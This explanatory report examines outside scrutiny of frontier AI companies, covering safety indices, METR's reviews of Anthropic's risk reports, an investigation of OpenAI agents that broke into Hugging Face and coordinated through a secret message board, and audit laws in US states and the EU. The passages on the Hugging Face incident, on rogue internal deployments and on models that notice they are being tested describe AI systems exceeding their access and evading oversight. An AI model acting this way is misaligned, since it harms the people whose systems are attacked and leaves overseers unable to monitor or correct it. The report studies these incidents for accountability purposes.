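The rise in scores in 2024 was partly real, because companies publicly disclosed new information on an average of about 17 questions each. But only 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached took part, and those with little to disclose could decline. Companies could also gain points by submitting information they had already documented internally. The researchers did not measure whether any company changed how it collected training data or tested its models more carefully as a result.

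The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Meta dropped from 60 points to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Both may well have become more secretive, but the questions were also harder, and the average now included companies that the index had not scored before. To find out how much companies had changed, the researchers would have to ask the same companies the old questions again. IBM scored 95 on the new questions, so it was possible to do well on them.

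The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives AI companies letter grades, and its expert panel considers their conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is more capable than people.

Some grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index have risen since the first edition in December 2024, but there is little sign that the index caused the changes at Meta and OpenAI described here. Meta went from an F to a D by July 2025, having published its first safety framework in February. But it had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one by then, so the framework was probably in progress before anyone graded the company. OpenAI gained credit for being the only company to publish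 its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after journalists exposed the restrictive agreements it imposed on departing staff.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the US government in 2023. The average company earned a little over half the points. Eleven earned nothing for protecting their model weights. The scores rest on public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero. There has been only one round of scoring, so the scores cannot show whether the companies improved afterwards.

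Reviewers have looked most closely at the safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so the comparison with older industries only partly explains the low scores.

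Companies scored lowest on the parts of a framework that would restrict what they could do. Most wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could decide on them. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues scored whether the text contained a commitment, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes.

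Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without explaining why. Several groups, including SaferAI, were already publishing scores of AI companies' safety policies, so a company that weakened its text could expect a lower score. Those companies evidently cared more about the freedom to change their plans. A company can have a good reason to revise a commitment that turned out to be impractical, but Stelling and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether a revision was justified unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons.

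### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly and has sometimes recorded what changed between drafts, which makes it easier to tell what effect its reviews had.

Anthropic released its first sabotage risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety framework. The report judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, and recommended that Anthropic track incidents and run more tests.

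The clearest benefit came from METR's examination of Anthropic, before the review was published. While answering METR's questions, Anthropic noticed that its own staff had misunderstood one another about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. METR said that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith.

The second report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but considered several steps in the argument weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted whether Anthropic's behavioural tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have noticed it was being tested and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks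 without a major incident.

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March, and expected the public version to follow the second. This means Anthropic revised its text before METR published its criticism. But Anthropic knew that METR planned to publish, and a company may correct a weak passage partly to prevent others from quoting it. Readers cannot distinguish that motive from a wish to get the argument right.

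METR's next review was harsher. It examined a section of a broader risk report from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

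METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists flaws in the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 45 per cent had to choose the same answer as people who put it at 1 per cent, although only the 1 per cent estimate would have supported a claim of very low risk. Parts of the survey were worded as if the aim was to rule the ability out. Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify what they meant. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

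METR also found a gap in the reasoning. If AI carried out all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress might become dangerously fast even though no model had fully replaced a researcher. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with that conclusion because METR's own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate research in an important field.

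The agreement allowed Anthropic to veto this review, but it did not do so and made no redactions. That counts in its favour, though a review that agrees the risk is very low is easier to let through than one that disagrees.

Assuming that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer, METR wrote a second version of its review that dropped one significant criticism and one minor one. The criticisms of the survey itself remained. To address them, Anthropic would have had to survey its staff again with better questions, rather than just edit the report.

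The review was also slow relative to the pace of model development. METR began on 6 March and finished both versions on 27 April, and they became public in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, came closer to what METR had asked for. METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking progress that speeds up before research is fully automated, and had recommended measurements that would give earlier warning. The report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic now estimated how much faster its models were improving. This is the best candidate for a substantive response to one of METR's reviews. But Anthropic might have made the same change without METR, since it was already watching the pace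 of improvement in February and its models had since become much more useful for research.

The most serious admission in the August report concerned something METR had not examined. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have revealed the problem. When Anthropic later searched the conversations with one of its models, it found 1,197 that it rated high risk, nearly all from its own teams or deliberate safety testing.

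METR published its first two reviews during those eleven months, but both were about sabotage. In the third, METR said it had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic fixed the gap four months before telling the public about it, so publication did not cause the fix. Having to report regularly may have made the admission more likely, because a company that must describe its safeguards every few months could only omit such a failure knowingly.

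In the same report, which was published without an outside review, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review but had not.

METR's review of the misalignment section followed more than two months later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto and made no redactions. It suggested changes to the review, and METR adopted some minor ones without altering its conclusions. There is no record so far of what Anthropic changed in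 response.

The 5 November review covered the August report's section on automated research. The public version of that section gave less indication than the private one that AI might already have doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share sale prospectus that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It had warned in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new one, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The day before the announcement, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that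 it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

The only evidence that the announcement was a response to METR is its timing. Anthropic did not adopt METR's view that models from July may have crossed the line. A company selling shares has a strong legal reason not to play down an important fact in its prospectus. METR had also been working with Anthropic's staff since August on the related assessment of Anthropic's research speed, so any influence could have come through those conversations. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

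Across the five reviews, Anthropic readily corrected particular statements and allowed METR's criticism to be published. Its larger changes all had a plausible cause besides the reviews. None of the reviews is known to have delayed a model or led Anthropic to restrict how its staff use one. In the four reviews whose verdicts are described here, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low, so it gave Anthropic little reason to do either.

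### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out what the agents had done and why. Their report for METR and Redwood Research was titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI asked for the investigation and set its limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators could look only at events from 7 to 13 July, when many of the key steps took place. OpenAI's own report also covered the time before the attack and the days after it. The two reports came out on the same day, at 91 and 37 pages.

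Much of the story was public before the outside investigators published their account. OpenAI had told a security conference on 5 August that its agents had coordinated through a secret message board. One of the investigators recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that their work began a week before that talk. OpenAI knew when it gave the talk that the investigators were going to publish.

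The investigators also examined the agents' behaviour independently. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI itself disclosed in its own report that it had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

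Some readers thought that OpenAI got more credit than it deserved. One comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong criticised the company for demanding extremely restrictive terms and then claiming to have had an independent investigation. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they note. The limits on what they could examine were more serious than the redactions.

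To judge what the report achieved, it helps to put it among the other events of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March | A METR employee tests Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company |
| May | METR reports that agents inside four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says the agents were its own, and members of Congress propose compulsory audits within days |
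| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| September | Amodei and then Altman promise access for embedded evaluators, and six companies sign the White House accord |
| October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI announce their arrangements with evaluators |

The first bills in Congress and Anthropic's search of its own records came before the investigation was published on 26 August, so it cannot have caused them. The attack and the companies' disclosures were enough to cause both.

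Both companies made their September promises after the report, but also after the attack, and while they were preparing to sell shares and Congress was asking questions. METR's May report offers a rough comparison. It had warned about agents acting without permission inside the same companies, with evidence from the companies' own systems, but the promises came only after agents had broken into someone else's systems. The warning alone seems to have influenced the companies much less than the incident did.

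The investigation may still have influenced what the companies promised. After the attack, Amodei and Altman offered to give outsiders access, when they could have offered more security staff or another report of their own. The investigators had just shown that outsiders could examine a sensitive subject at short notice and publish a report, and they had been open about what they could not see. However, the idea was older than the incident, since Anthropic had already tried embedded access in March.

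METR was more specific than either chief executive about the access an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, the company would remove parts of the training data and train again to see whether the behaviour changed. METR suggested that a narrower investigation could come first so that the public got the basic facts sooner.

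OpenAI has since granted part of this in its pilot with METR. It also widened its internal monitoring after METR ran an outside test, which METR published in October.

The reader who criticised the terms of the August investigation wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air accidents. The reader proposed that if companies would not allow this voluntarily, legislators should require them to submit to an investigation after any incident above a set level of severity.

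## Laws that require audits or publication

OpenAI could set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation because no American law required it to admit outside investigators. Three states and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish safety information, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, and that requirement starts in 2028.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
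|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed |
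| What goes only to government | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | Full frameworks, full model reports, incident reports |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly | No, but the Code expects outside testing, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
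| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; Commission's powers August 2026 |

### How the states left audits out

California came close to requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The bill that followed, SB 53, takes "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The August 2025 draft still included yearly independent audits, according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, but the version Newsom signed that September did not.

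New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. An amendment in March 2026 aligned the act more closely with California's SB 53. It also gave a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York can add details without passing another law.

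Illinois used the same template and added the audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. A company might not have to report such an attack, partly because of how the law defines an incident. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Wider harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer first judges whether an event meets these conditions.

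Illinois developers will also have to assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through freedom-of-information requests. Starting in 2029, the state will produce a yearly report that combines incidents without naming the companies.

### The Illinois audit

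The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells products built on a developer's models could audit that developer.

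The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test a model or interview staff.

The audit covers the company's compliance with the Act, mainly whether it published an adequate framework, followed it and reported on new models. An auditor could find full compliance at a company whose framework requires very little. However, the same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes that ban seriously will have to check the company's safety claims against its internal evidence, which is much closer to the kind of audit Brundage and colleagues proposed.

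The auditor's report has to describe its methods, the kind of information it reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the rules. It doesn't have to list what the auditor asked for but did not get. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The company makes the redactions itself. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. METR could tell readers that Anthropic's redactions in November covered most of its best evidence, but the Illinois Act doesn't give auditors the right to disclose this.

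Officials may not see much more than the public. The Act requires the company to send them the redacted copy of the report, and if they request access to the report, they also get it "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to receive some. If officials see only the redacted version, nobody outside the company and its auditor can check whether a redaction was justified.

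The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that skips its first audit. For a company just large enough to fall under the rule, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. An audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance could cost more than the fine, by their rough estimates. Repeated violations carry fines of up to $3 million each. A company that openly refused an audit would also have to explain itself to customers and investors.

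### The European rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

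Signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators before they release a model, as well as running their own tests. The Code makes two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that already met the Code's conditions. It also doesn't need them if it looked early for suitable evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

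Few groups can test frontier models, so a company might often find none available. A company could also deter good evaluators by offering them poor access or restrictive terms. The Commission would have to examine what the company offered evaluators as well as whether it found one.

The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories should give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable public models, to the models' written reasoning where it exists, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They should not sue these evaluators or close their accounts for good-faith work that follows certain rules. A company can normally delay publication of a finding by up to 30 working days, or longer if publication would materially increase the risk. Google's Project Zero imposes a similar deadline on software makers.

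A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office its full framework and a full report on each model, including any available reports by outside evaluators. It publishes summaries of these documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summaries can leave out commercially sensitive information.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to show whether the provider complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The provider must then give access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".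 The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market.

The European Commission can send in outside experts to evaluate a model without the developer's consent, and no American state has comparable powers over frontier models. But the experts work under confidentiality rules, and the EU's AI Act does not require the Commission to publish their findings, so officials could act on an evaluation without the public learning the results.

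### Is testing before release exempt?

Lawyers disagree about how far the Commission can investigate what happens before a model reaches the market. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before that point. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers incidents in which agents escape from a company's test environment, even if the agents then break into other people's systems. On that view, the victims can rely on computer-crime law, but the AI Act does not apply.

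The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks into a real company is plainly acting in the real world, but the developer can argue that the test was meant to be a simulation and that an accidental escape does not make it real-world testing.

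Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It obliges providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Code also expects companies to assess risks before release. If everything before release were exempt, these provisions would have little to apply to. The developers' best answer is that the duties begin when a model goes on the market and only then require the company to account for earlier work. That reading would still let the Commission ask about the testing of a model now on sale, but perhaps not about the testing of one the company never released.

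A broad exemption would reward a company for keeping a troublesome model in-house, where staff could go on using it. But if every failed experiment could lead to an investigation, developers might run fewer of the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has an audit-and-publish law for a much simpler technology. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, post the results, and tell applicants about the tool. Auditors report an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

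For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because many may not have used such tools. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

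Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply, and its audit would not have appeared.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

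The state AI laws use firmer tests of who is covered, such as whether a company used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, though outsiders may not know the figure. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered. Officials and journalists can ask a well-known company why it is missing from the list, which nobody could easily do with thousands of New York employers.

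### Audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoided the problem of coverage by having the European Commission name the companies that need audits. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire and pay an independent auditor every year, and publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will respond, and must publish that response too.

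The first reports came out in late 2024. Readers could find the audits of the largest platforms, which was a better result than New York City's. The auditors, many of them from big accountancy firms, recorded failures, including negative conclusions on particular duties. Because the audits are annual, readers could use the second round to check whether a platform had dealt with an earlier criticism.

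The reports were less useful on the difficult questions. The Act requires platforms to assess broad risks, such as harm to elections or to children's mental health, but there is no agreed way to judge these assessments. Auditors often checked whether the platform had a reasonable process, using definitions and benchmarks that the platform supplied. Some gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which avoided prejudging the inquiry but left readers without an independent view of the most disputed matters.

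The audits also cannot be credited with the Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, because the Commission opened that investigation two years earlier, before any audit existed. A large fine gives platforms a reason to take a negative audit opinion seriously, but there is little evidence yet of how much effect the audits themselves have had.

### The White House accord

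The US federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), sets out four layers of control: each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it independently, and have a board committee receive their reports. None of these layers requires a company to publish anything.

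Stan reports that the White House added dates in December. Companies have until 31 December to hire an auditor, set up the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. Companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they settle the standards, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

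Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This warning is not a legal penalty, though it may worry a company that wants government contracts.

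Other laws could still apply to what companies say about the accord. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had hired an auditor could face a deception case. California and Illinois also ban materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But a company that hired an auditor for a trivial job and described it accurately would break neither the accord nor these laws.

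Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but the criticism is correct. It also applies in part to Illinois, whose law requires "demonstrated competence" but doesn't specify who judges it. The accord's signatories left room for a later law, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

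### The argument over compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory audits want outside scrutiny to continue even when a company finds it inconvenient. A developer can end or narrow a voluntary arrangement, as Apollo Research says OpenAI did. Commercial pressure is another reason. Duball cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing and staff concerns about security went unheeded. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

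The vice president said when the accord was announced that the Trump administration prefers to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Voluntary scrutiny has moved faster than legislation in one respect, since METR already has broader access at Anthropic than the Illinois law clearly guarantees to any auditor in 2028. A mandate could even reduce access if companies come to treat the legal minimum as sufficient. But these voluntary arrangements followed a serious attack and threats of legislation, and nothing obliges a less willing company to copy them.

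Cost is a weak objection to audits of the companies now covered. Even a $1 million audit would take at most 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company above the $500 million threshold, though staff time and delays could cost more than the fee. Desai worries that smaller developers, which the state laws exempt, could struggle to pay if customers began to expect the same audits from everyone.

Companies also object to following different rules in each state. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The three laws share most of their definitions and thresholds, so they differ less than that order suggests. Illinois will also let a company follow an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's own if the federal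 rule includes independent audits. No such rule exists, so a successful federal challenge would remove the audit requirement without replacing it.

A more serious objection is that standards are premature. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there is no agreed way to audit whether a model might deceive its developer. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and a detailed testing rule could become outdated just as quickly. Legislators can require audits but leave the methods to a body that can update them. They can also start with claims that auditors already know how to check, such as whether staff followed a written procedure. Mandatory audits would give evaluators paying clients and therefore a reason to develop better methods. But without an agreed minimum standard, those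 clients could choose whichever auditor asks the fewest questions. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that rules would keep careful firms from being undercut.

Opponents also fear that companies will concentrate on passing the audit. The Illinois law makes this likely in one respect, because it fines companies for breaking frameworks they wrote themselves. Lawyers will advise them to promise less, and many frameworks are already vague. The law requires each framework to cover ten subjects and makes the company justify any material change. This makes it harder to drop a subject, but a company can still address all ten in vague terms. To prevent this, regulators would need to set minimum commitments, which again risks setting standards too early.

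Supporters of mandates also disagree about secrecy. The Illinois and European rules largely grant developers the confidentiality they argue for. But if companies can redact freely, a compulsory report may reveal less to the public than some voluntary ones do. A regulator who reads the complete report can check the redactions without giving secrets to competitors. The EU's regulator can read the complete report, but it is unclear whether a regulator in Illinois can. Even in the EU, citizens have to trust officials to act on what they read. Officials don't always do so, as when US officials let the Tuskegee study continue in 1969 after reading nearly all the facts.
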